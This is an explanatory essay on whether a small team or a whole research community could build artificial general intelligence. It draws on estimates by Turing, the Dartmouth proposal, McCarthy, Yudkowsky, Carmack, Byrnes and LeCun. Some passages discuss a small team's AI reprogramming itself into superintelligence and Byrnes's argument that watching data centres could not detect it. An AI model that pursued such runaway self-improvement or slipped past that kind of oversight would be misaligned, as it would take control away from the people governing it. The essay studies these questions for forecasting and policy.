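# Can a small team build artificial general intelligence, or is it a long, collective effort?

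## What the dispute is about and how it began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly any intellectual task a person can. Researchers disagree about how many people it would take to build one. Some researchers and company founders think the field lacks only a few ideas, which a handful of people could find and turn into a program. Others expect the work to need the whole research community, and still others think a few very large companies can do it by themselves. The answer affects how much warning the rest of the world would get, since a small team is easier to overlook than an industry. The question is almost as old as the electronic computer, and the first people to ask it gave numerical estimates.

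### The terms

AGI contrasts with narrow AI, which handles one task or a small range of them, such as recognising images or transcribing speech. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) defines AGI as AI that can match people at every cognitive task they can perform. Other writers use "human-level AI", "strong AI" or "high-level machine intelligence" for roughly the same thing. The definition affects estimates of the effort required, because a machine that holds a convincing conversation would take less work to build than one that can learn any profession. "Human-level" may also understate the goal. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when AGI is near, points out that a machine with human-level intelligence would keep the advantages that computers already have. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in nearly every intellectual field.

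Most current work towards AGI builds on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. Developers train it mainly to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, reason and act. All AI systems were narrow until a few years before 2024, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, but LLMs can do a growing range of tasks.

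Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second for 100 days without pause, they perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in total, and someone has to pay for the chips and the electricity. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same ability with less compute, or more ability with the same compute. A new training method that reaches last year's test score with half the operations is a twofold gain, and it may have come from one person's idea.

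### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that a small team could build AGI may mean that building it takes few people, little compute, little time or no outside help. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

The size of the team and the amount of compute required can vary independently. Ten researchers might work out the right method and then need a giant data centre to train a model with it, so a small team could still need an enormous budget. Or a program that runs on a laptop could take hundreds of specialists decades to write.

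How long the work takes is a separate question from how many people it needs. A large community may be quick, because its members try many approaches at once and read each other's results, while three people who lack one idea may spend their whole lives without finding it. Effort is usually measured in person-years (one person's work for one year), which combine team size and time into a single number. Sixty people working for fifty years and 3,000 people working for one year both come to 3,000 person-years, but the larger group might not finish in a year, because some steps can't start until others are done.

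Two people can agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about its size if one counts only its staff and the other counts everyone whose work went into it. A team of ten could supply the last missing piece in a year while relying for nearly everything else on a shared research base: other people's papers, software, data and chips, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A company with thousands of staff that designed its own chips and gathered its own data would rely on outsiders much less, but nobody would call it a small team.

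### Sixty workers for fifty years

The English mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early estimate in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years computers would play it well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

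Turing estimates the labour in the closing section, on learning machines. He thought the problem was mainly one of programming. The machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, he thought, because the parts that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But they needed more storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9. About 10^7 was already practicable.

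Turing estimated that about sixty workers might finish the program in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", which makes 3,000 person-years. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. He did not write out the rest of the calculation, but his figures are consistent. If a digit of program fills about one digit of storage, a program of 10^9 digits takes a million days of work, and sixty people working every day for fifty years supply about 1.1 million days (60 × 50 × 365).

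Turing's figure is a poor estimate of the work needed to build AGI, because it covers only a program that can get through five minutes of typed conversation, allows for no mistakes, and assumes that the sixty workers already know what to write. Turing used it to argue for a different approach, and in his next sentence he asks for a "more expeditious method".

Turing proposed building a "child machine". Programmers would write a program that simulates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, in which case the program might be easy to write. He assumed teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The first attempt would probably fail, so the experimenter would have to see how well the machine learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution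 but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose a change that is likely to fix it. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success.

Turing gave no headcount for the child machine, and it is hard to see how he could have. Sixty people can divide up the work of writing knowledge by hand, but a short learning program has to be discovered, and nobody can tell from its length how long that will take. One person might find it in a year, or a whole field might miss it for a century. The modern argument that a few people could build AGI depends heavily on the possibility that the part humans must write is small, even if what the machine then learns is vast.

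### Ten people for a summer

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, sought support for a "2 month, 10 man study" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. That is twenty person-months, or about 1.7 person-years, which is about 1/1,800 of Turing's figure.

In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues undertook to look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these. They also conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but they offered this as the premise of the study and put no date on it. Readers often mistake the proposal for a promise to solve intelligence in a summer. *In the beginning,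 Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* describes how its author, who had known the proposal only for its "absurd optimism", read the whole document and was impressed by its choice of problems. The 1.7 person-years would have covered only a start, so the figure does not conflict with Turing's 3,000.

John McCarthy, the mathematician who led the writing of the proposal, had heard about workshops that the Defense Department ran, and thought that a lot of smart people together could make substantial progress in a summer. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he called this "very much over optimistic". The participants also never formed a team. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *John McCarthy* (2024) describes a "rolling workshop", and McCarthy thought it almost certain that the participants were never all there at once. Allen Newell and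 Herbert Simon, whose work he considered the furthest ahead, came for just a few days.

Some of the ideas from Dartmouth led to results later, and elsewhere. McCarthy took the idea of list processing from Newell and Simon, disliked their programming language, and in the autumn of 1958 started on his own, Lisp, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Marvin Minsky suggested that a program for proving geometry theorems should attempt only statements that are true in a diagram, and Nathaniel Rochester assigned the work to Herbert Gelernter, a new PhD at IBM. Dartmouth is poor evidence either way about what ten people can do in two months, because the group never worked together for that long.

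The proposal's view of compute is close to Turing's. McCarthy and his colleagues allowed that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of them. The founders of the field thus held fairly firmly to the claim that little compute is needed, whatever they thought about the number of people.

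Other forecasts included a cost. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, quotes several guesses by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good supposed that a machine able to help design a better one might cost $100 million. In 1962 he guessed a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. If the whole 1962 budget had gone on staff, at an assumed $20,000 per person per year, $500 million would have paid for 25,000 person-years of work, with a range from 2,500 to 250,000. The money presumably had to cover hardware too, so the true amount of staff time would be lower.

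### "You want the Einsteins first"

McCarthy came to doubt that anyone could draw up such a budget. In a 1973 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that humans can. But he thought no one understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a substantial chance of producing it by a set time. He compared the problem to designing an artificial animal in DNA with specified properties that would breed true.

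Four years later he put the same view as a joke. He told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He expected this to take between five and 500 years. The earliest version Muehlhauser could find is in a 1977 article. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres dates a longer version to 1978. It adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, after the physicists who worked out electromagnetism. Torres gives no source, so the 1977 wording is safer to quote.

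McCarthy's point was more or less that scientific insight can't be measured in person-years. A government can order and pay for a Manhattan Project, like the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but it can't do the same for the insight that has to come first. That is why his range of dates spans two orders of magnitude, even though his joking list of requirements is precise to one decimal place. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* presents the same sequence seriously. Once researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining questions clearly, a "runway" comes into view, along which a massively funded engineering project could reach AGI. The paper concluded in 2020 that basic research on AGI was much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the Manhattan Project.

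McCarthy held to his view for the rest of his career. In lecture slides from 2004, he asked whether a thousandfold gain in computer speed or bigger neural networks would be enough, and answered no. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He also wrote that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading, so he thought Turing's child machine was still out of reach. Very large neural networks have since learned a great deal from text, so his 2004 answer has aged badly in that respect. Whether they can reach AGI without another Einstein is still in dispute.

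His contemporaries also disagreed about dates. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser reports, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would have adult human-level intelligence. About 27 per cent chose twenty years or less, 32 per cent twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent more than fifty.

### Who could build it, and how long it would take

People now hold three main positions on who can build AGI. The first is that a few people could find the missing ideas and program them, as the programmer John Carmack and the researcher Steven Byrnes have each argued. The second is that it will take the whole research community, as Yann LeCun said in 2015, when he ran AI research at Facebook. The third is that only a few very large companies can do it, because only they can pay for the computers and staff. Someone who holds any of these positions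 may expect AGI within a few years or not for many decades.

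## The case that a few people could build AGI

The best-known picture of a small team building AGI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 he argued about the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, and in June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Carmack and Byrnes have since made their own cases. Yudkowsky, Carmack and Byrnes all think that only a few ideas are missing for AGI, but they disagree about how much hardware it needs and how fast it would then improve.

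### A brain in a box in a basement

In the live debate, Yudkowsky described the scenario he and his colleagues usually imagined, using someone else's phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a programming team much like the AGI projects of the time finds some deep new insights and combines them with what other scientists have published. It works in private for a while and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The humans have to build only this first version, because each version then designs a better one, as I. J. Good had suggested, and soon the AI is far ahead of everyone.

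Yudkowsky put the number of missing insights at about ten. He went through the MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences and compared what researchers seemed to understand with what they didn't. He used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as the measure of one insight. He was sure the field needed more than one and fewer than a thousand, and he thought a hundred was probably too many. He admitted that this was more a feeling than a measurement, and another reader could easily have come up with fifty.

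Yudkowsky's evidence that a few changes can matter so much came from chimpanzees. Their ancestors split from ours about five million years ago, and brain scans show almost the same areas in both species, some of them larger in humans. He argued that evolution had no time to add much complicated machinery, yet chimpanzees do no science. He also gave a rough speed limit for natural selection. If two parents have sixteen children and only two reproduce, selection has produced three bits of information in one generation. One published limit is about one bit per generation, though he mentioned another argument for a faster rate. At one bit per generation and twenty years to a generation, five million years gives 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, which is less than a thousand lines of computer code.

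Yudkowsky also thought that people mistake confusion for difficulty. A star is obviously hard to build, because someone would have to gather a vast amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind feels like an enormous task because nobody knows how to do it, but it might be fairly easy for someone who did. If so, extra staff and computers would do little good until someone worked out how. It would make more sense to find bright enough researchers and let them work for years without asking for progress reports.

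His own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would keep publishing. The team in the basement is therefore small but draws freely on other people's research. Hanson, who thought that a mind's power comes mostly from the knowledge and skills it contains, gave the scenario only a small chance.

### A program that one person could write

John Carmack was the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake and later chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus. He announced in 2019 that he would work on AGI. He wrote in the announcement, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, that he had wondered how he would fare with a problem whose solution wasn't in sight. His startup, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in August 2022.

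John Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2022) that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, which one person could conceivably write. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (2023), he contrasted this with the Chrome web browser, which has 20 to 30 million lines, more than anyone could type in a lifetime. If a programmer finishes twenty lines a day and works 250 days a year, 30,000 lines would take six years and 25 million would take 5,000.

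Existing AI systems give this claim some support. Carmack estimated that the core code of GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, was thousands of lines long. He estimated about the same for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He acknowledged that both depend on a large body of supporting software that other people wrote. Line counts also leave out the failed experiments that preceded the working version, which probably took far more effort than writing the final code.

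Carmack expects fewer than six missing insights, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He suspects that all of them have clear forerunners in the existing literature. Some ideas from the 1970s through the 1990s may have failed only because computers were too slow. He guesses that one missing insight might be a general source of reward that makes a system curious and gives it goals, replacing the separate scores that programmers now write for each task.

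Carmack said the entire code for AGI would fit easily on a thumb drive. The system's early experience might fit on one too. He wants his systems to watch television and play video games at about 30 frames a second. A year of that nonstop would be nearly a billion frames (30 × 31.5 million seconds). If each frame were compressed to about a kilobyte, which is blurry but watchable, the whole year would take up about a terabyte, the capacity of a large thumb drive. A small team could certainly collect that much video, but whether a machine can learn enough from it depends on insights nobody has found yet.

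Carmack is more cautious about hardware. He expects the first human-level system to need thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models). He said it might cost $1,000 an hour to run at first and a dollar an hour after a couple of decades of hardware improvements. He therefore rejects the explosive ending of Yudkowsky's story. Data centres take years to build, and an AI that engineers had fitted to one set of chips and connections couldn't simply copy itself onto other machines.

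Carmack thinks a few people could get AGI started, but he expects many more to finish it. His target for the small team is something like a toddler with learning difficulties, which can learn from a favourite TV show and from the people around it. Once that exists, he would bring in an "army of engineers", psychologists and scientists to study and teach it.

Carmack gave a 55 to 60 per cent chance that someone would reach this stage by about 2030. By 2023 he had settled on 60 per cent, with 95 per cent by 2050. He gave himself only a couple of per cent. He told Dallas Innovates that his own attempt would probably fail and that a team of researchers was still more likely to succeed. He thought it worth trying because the big laboratories hire from the same pool of academics and reproduce each other's work within months, so somebody ought to search elsewhere. If fifty people each made an independent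 attempt with a 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98^50), so success would be likely only because many people had tried, even though one person might get the credit.

### What the genome limits

Yudkowsky, Carmack and Byrnes all argue from the size of the human genome that the program for general intelligence can't be very long. Byrnes, in his essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), makes the small-team case more fully than the other two do. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky estimated that at least 90 per cent of this is junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body. Carmack estimated about 40 megabytes for the brain, and added that evolution had not packed this information tightly.

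The limit is real, but it allows far more code than Carmack estimates. At 40 bytes per line, his 40 megabytes would hold about a million lines, while 30,000 lines would take only 1.2 megabytes. To get down to tens of thousands of lines, he has to assume that most of the brain's share is padding or handles things a computer doesn't need, such as growing blood vessels, which may well be right. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* puts the brain's share at only 1 megabyte, which would agree with Carmack's figure, but points out that short code can still take a long time to reverse-engineer.

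There are 2^8,000,000 different strings of one megabyte, and evolution took billions of years to find ours. Researchers should be far quicker, because they don't search blindly and can study brains directly. But the genome argument is not enough to estimate how many researchers it would take to build AGI, or how long they would need.

The genome also isn't a complete program. It works only inside a cell, whose chemistry turns DNA into proteins, and the growing tissue does part of the construction. A programmer would have to replace whatever parts of that process matter to intelligence, and nobody knows how much code that would add.

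Most of what an adult brain contains comes from development and experience rather than directly from DNA. Carmack cited a figure of up to 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each stored just one bit, they would hold 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much as the whole genome. DNA therefore can't specify each connection and can only set rules for how connections grow and change. This supports the small-team case because programmers could likewise write the learning rules and leave the rest to training, much as Turing hoped to do with his child machine.

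Culture supplies another large part. Byrnes emphasizes that a single brain design, without modification, invented farming, science and rockets. But people with that design lived for a very long time without them, and the inventions came from many generations who built on each other's work. A new AGI could catch up by reading what they wrote, so its builders wouldn't have to repeat that work, though the AGI would still depend on it.

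### A "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI and hopes that the people trying to build it will fail until someone knows how to make it safe. He calls his own conclusion unpopular and says he is very unhappy to hold it. Unlike Carmack, who has investors, he has no obvious motive to exaggerate, though he could still be wrong.

Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI. People can start a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other kind of being, and he thinks an AGI should be able to do the same without help from people. He doesn't think LLMs will ever manage this. In his view, they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He expects someone to find the core eventually and start a different basic approach to building AI.

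Byrnes's evidence that the core exists is the human brain, particularly the cortex, its folded outer layer. He regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with six or so layers of neurons. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. A correct and complete theory would let programmers write a simulation that could see, talk, reason and run a business, because the cortex does all of these things. Existing simulations are toys, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

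This argument is hard to fault as an existence proof. Brains are physical objects that learn, and no one can yet build a machine that learns in the same way. But the argument does not show that the algorithm is short or that a few people will find it. Byrnes argues separately that it is short, citing the small genome, the uniform cortex and the brief time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

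Byrnes also expects such a system to need no separate engineering for each job. Today a company that wants to use AI for an industrial design task has to adapt the AI to that task. Many researchers expect future AIs to do this adapting themselves, but Byrnes thinks it will no longer be needed. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice, and a machine with the same kind of learning algorithm could do that too. If Byrnes is right, a small team would avoid most of the work that thousands of engineers do at AI companies.

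### One gaming GPU

Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI running at human speed will need roughly one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. He bases this on his views about which computations the brain performs, and defends it elsewhere. He also says the new paradigm will need about a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022. His benchmark is GPT-4, which he puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new paradigm would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

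He concedes that training might take many months with only a gaming GPU. But he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres, and to get from a random starting state to an adult level in perhaps a couple of weeks. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, ten would perform about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in two weeks.

A commenter on the essay gave a higher but still modest figure, estimating that a human lifetime's worth of computation is perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. The commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. Spread over thirty years, 3 × 10^23 FLOP is about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. At the same price, the compute that Byrnes expects would cost about $13,000.

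A university department or a small company could afford either sum. Research takes more than one training run, but a hundred runs at $200,000 each would cost $20 million, which is what Carmack raised. It is uncertain whether a machine can learn as efficiently as a person. Another commenter asked why anyone should start from one lifetime rather than from all of evolution, which used far more data. The first commenter agreed that both deserve some weight, but gave evolution less because it is so wasteful. He or she put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20 per cent if current progress fizzles out.

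Arithmetic may not be the right measure. Another commenter argued that the brain's advantage lies in moving information between a huge number of connections, and passed on an unchecked estimate from OpenAI's o3 model that matching it would take 5,000 GPUs. That number deserves little trust, but Carmack, who has spent his career making programs run fast on limited hardware, also pointed to memory and connections between chips as the bottleneck and expected to need thousands of GPUs. His estimate and Byrnes's differ by a factor of about a thousand, and neither has a working system to show who is right.

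### Thirty person-years or millions

Byrnes's most unusual claim is that once the new paradigm starts to look impressive, getting from there to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the calendar time. He reads *AI 2027*, a scenario that extrapolates from today's LLMs, as estimating millions of person-years for the same step.

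The 30 person-years cover only the work done after the new paradigm is clearly relevant to AGI, for example because people use it widely for intellectual work or because it does useful things that LLMs can't. Byrnes says that reaching this point takes a lot of work, but he doesn't estimate how much. Researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, without success. A new approach will also attract little money or attention until it can do something LLMs can't.

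Byrnes thinks the early stage takes most of the work because brain-like systems learn differently from LLMs. In his view, LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This made them useful quickly, but it is less clear how to improve them once they have absorbed what people know. A brain-like system has to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned board games such as chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero from nothing to the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond that took very little extra work. Deaf children in Nicaragua similarly created a grammatical language when they had none around them, whereas an LLM that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it.

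Byrnes argues that anything that could stop a system that learns in this way from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from becoming useful, long before anyone noticed it. Once the system works, developers can give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it and let the copies share what they learn. If they get stuck on a detail, they can look for the brain's solution in about 100,000 neuroscience papers. Progress could be slow only if some obstacle allowed impressive results but held up superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes can't think of one.

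Byrnes's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't depend on the AI improving itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the growth of machine intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Yudkowsky emphasised the effort. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as arguing that human brains and institutions are so inefficient that AIs would soon be much better than people at AI research. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once someone understands the core, so ordinary human effort would be enough. An AI good enough to do the research would already have the general ability researchers were looking for.

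In July 2026 Byrnes added a note on LLMs, which appear to have become many orders of magnitude more efficient through a long series of improvements over many years. He thinks this account is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to LLMs' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't need.

In Byrnes's account, a group of fifteen finishes building AGI only after possibly hundreds of others have contributed to the stage he calls hard. He says that progress currently depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish their papers and code, and he expects success in "probably 5 to 25 years".

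### Whether someone would have found it already

A sceptic might say that if a far better approach to AI existed, someone would have found it by now, because it would be worth a fortune. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that AI systems will get gradually better at improving themselves, and that slightly less impressive systems will appear before any very powerful one. He also doubted that Yudkowsky understood how research works, and mentioned Yudkowsky's view that AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. He did not clearly call that view a failed prediction, since he used the word "incorrectly" for a forecast about the Higgs boson that he listed before it.

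Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make people a lot of money, but he lists some exceptions that could have come years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics that was still unproven when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. An answer can also take a long time to find and still be simple. In Byrnes's account, statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

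These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time. They are less convincing as models for AGI, since a better suitcase didn't transform the economy. Byrnes's most relevant case is the nuclear chain reaction, which he includes only tentatively because it had to wait for advances in nuclear physics. He suggests that a similar gap in understanding is delaying the next paradigm. But a large international community worked out the physics, so the case doesn't support small teams over large ones.

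A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave a stronger form of the objection. Someone will have an inefficient version of the new paradigm before anyone has an efficient one, and a company with a huge data centre can make that work first, so a small team with the best idea might still come second. The commenter expects that, more than a year before a gaming GPU could train a superintelligence, somebody will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers could also get useful results sooner by combining the early version with LLMs or by training it on human text as well.

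Byrnes replied that mixing in imitation would probably do harm. When a person hears something she doesn't understand, she asks what it means, and a module that made her repeat the words automatically would get in the way of her learning. The commenter answered that people learn a lot from each other's example, and that a machine with more data could do so better.

The two also disagreed about AlphaZero. The commenter measured its progress in standard deviations of human playing strength, and estimated a gain of two to four for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled human (two standard deviations above the median) to strongly superhuman play (7.5 above) would take about 30 to 300 times as much compute. If a skilled-human AGI cost $200,000 to train, a strongly superhuman one would cost $6 million to $60 million, which a startup could raise. But for AI at the level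 of top humans, the commenter expected a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same improvement would then take nearly 40,000 times as much compute and cost almost $8 billion. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would lower that cost, but Byrnes expects the work of finding better algorithms to be almost finished by then.

### Whether LLMs will get there first

LLMs might reach superintelligence before any other approach is ready. Byrnes doesn't believe they will, even with more training and tools, but he doesn't argue the point in the essay. He admits he could be wrong, supports planning for that possibility, and expects the answer to become clear quite soon. If he is wrong, the rest of his case matters much less, because superintelligence would already exist by the time a small team developed a new paradigm.

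AI agents built on LLMs might also discover the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only in the way that search engines and programming software have. He says he would be just as worried about what follows the discovery if agents did make it. But it would make a large difference to the number of people needed. A team of five with thousands of capable AI researchers would be small only in its number of human members, and whoever could pay to run the most agents would have an advantage.

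One commenter drew a more relaxed conclusion from Byrnes's doubts about LLMs. Neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. The commenter therefore saw no strong reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years if LLMs stall. Byrnes's own range of 5 to 25 years easily allows for a longer wait.

### Whether the brain's algorithm is simple

Evolution works by small steps, and each step has to be useful more or less by itself. One of the essay's commenters argued from this that the brain's algorithm must consist of many separate innovations, perhaps twenty, which the genome could easily hold. Researchers might find a few of them and get a weak or very expensive AGI, then need a long time to find the rest. In that case, thirty person-years would look far too low.

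Byrnes answered that an AI with some of the parts missing wouldn't impress anyone, because to do that it would have to do things that LLMs can't. Another commenter supported him with a comparison to steam engines. Inventors developed them gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Likewise, evolution could have had useful intermediate stages that researchers copying the brain will never see. This is a good reply, but it applies best if researchers copy the brain. If they invent their own version step by step, as LLM developers did, they may pass through many useful stages.

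LLMs also show that a system can be simple to explain but slow to develop. One commenter estimated that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet the field needed years of research to get from the basic design to today's systems. In a 2026 note, Byrnes attributes those years to the data and compute that LLMs need. Nobody can test that explanation on a paradigm that doesn't exist yet.

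Researchers may also have found the simple core already. A commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's judgement that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also noted that several designs quite different from the transformer, the standard design for LLMs, perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that most further gains come from scale. If so, Byrnes is right that intelligence has a simple core but wrong about who benefits, because the companies with the most chips would have the advantage.

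### What it would mean for policy

Byrnes expects that once the new paradigm is known, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks that watching giant data centres would help only slightly, because ten H100s are cheap, common and almost impossible to track. Many proposals for governing AI depend on there being only a handful of companies to regulate, with giant data centres that inspectors can find.

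He sees little hope of controlling the research either. It consists of people testing small models and putting the results online, and he can't imagine a government treating such papers as nuclear secrets. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional. He warns that campaigns against LLMs might backfire, because researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies of the campaigners.

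He thinks a deliberate slowdown would be possible only if one group were far ahead, kept its algorithms secret and chose to use its lead for testing, which might gain some months. He also expects the developers to reach superintelligence before they release any product, so the public and regulators would have no weaker version to learn from. He advises working out now how to make brain-like AI safe, while it still looks irrelevant.

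Carmack holds a similar belief about the code but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He considers most safety work premature and wouldn't fund it until a system reaches the toddler stage, because he thinks there will be time for the debate afterwards. A thief who took the code on a thumb drive would still need the right data centre and would have to train the system. If the first AGI needs thousands of GPUs, as he expects, governments that watch large data centres would have a fair chance of noticing it, even if one person had written the program.

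## The case that no single group can build it alone

In 2015, Yann LeCun, then director of Facebook's AI research laboratory (FAIR), said the film plot in which "some isolated guy in Alaska" builds a working AI far ahead of everyone else's was "completely impossible", according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*. He added that no single organisation, even a big company, could solve the problem by itself, and that it would take the entire research and development community.

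LeCun's own laboratory had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers in New York, Menlo Park and Paris, fewer people than Turing's sixty. Its long-term goal was a system LeCun would call "unambiguously intelligent", but he didn't expect his staff to build it alone. He said they published "pretty much everything" and gave away a lot of their code. They also worked on Torch, a software library for AI, with researchers at Twitter and DeepMind.

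LeCun claimed in that interview that nobody will get far ahead of the field and that nobody can manage without it. Yudkowsky rejects the first claim, since his basement team ends up far ahead of everyone. He more or less accepts the second, because the team reads everyone else's papers. So does Carmack, who expects to find early versions of the missing ideas in old publications. The sharper disagreement is over whether a few people could take the last steps, and how long the others would need to catch up.

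### Ideas that several people have at once

If several groups tend to find the same idea at about the same time, no group can keep a long lead. LeCun's favourite example comes from his own laboratory. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) describes a learning system that can read from and write to a long-term memory while answering questions. In one demonstration, Facebook's researchers gave such a system short statements of the plot of *The Lord of the Rings* and asked where the ring was at various points.

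In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka of DeepMind also connected a neural network to an external memory. Their system learned simple procedures, such as copying and sorting, from examples. LeCun recalled in TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020) that DeepMind posted its paper three days after Facebook's because it didn't want to be "completely scooped". The submission records show a gap of five days, or three working days, from Wednesday 15 October to Monday 20 October 2014. In *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016), the blogger acolyer thought the two groups had worked independently.

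If DeepMind posted its paper because Facebook had just posted one, the five-day gap mostly reflects how quickly DeepMind reacted, and the coincidence was less close than the dates suggest. Still, hardly anyone could design, test and write up such a system in five days, so DeepMind must have done most of the work before Facebook's paper appeared.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus and natural selection, that two or more people had made independently. The usual explanation is that once the ingredients of an idea are widely known, several people will combine them. LeCun told TNW that Facebook and Google were never more than a few months apart in any particular technology.

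We can't tell from a list of shared discoveries how many other discoveries had only one finder. That depends on how crowded the field is. Suppose many groups work independently, and on average three of them find any given idea within ten years. If the finds are random (a Poisson distribution), about 80 per cent of ideas will have two or more finders, 15 per cent will have one, and 5 per cent will have none. If the average is one group per idea, only 26 per cent will have two or more finders, while 37 per cent will have one and 37 per cent none. More than half of the ideas found would then have a single finder.

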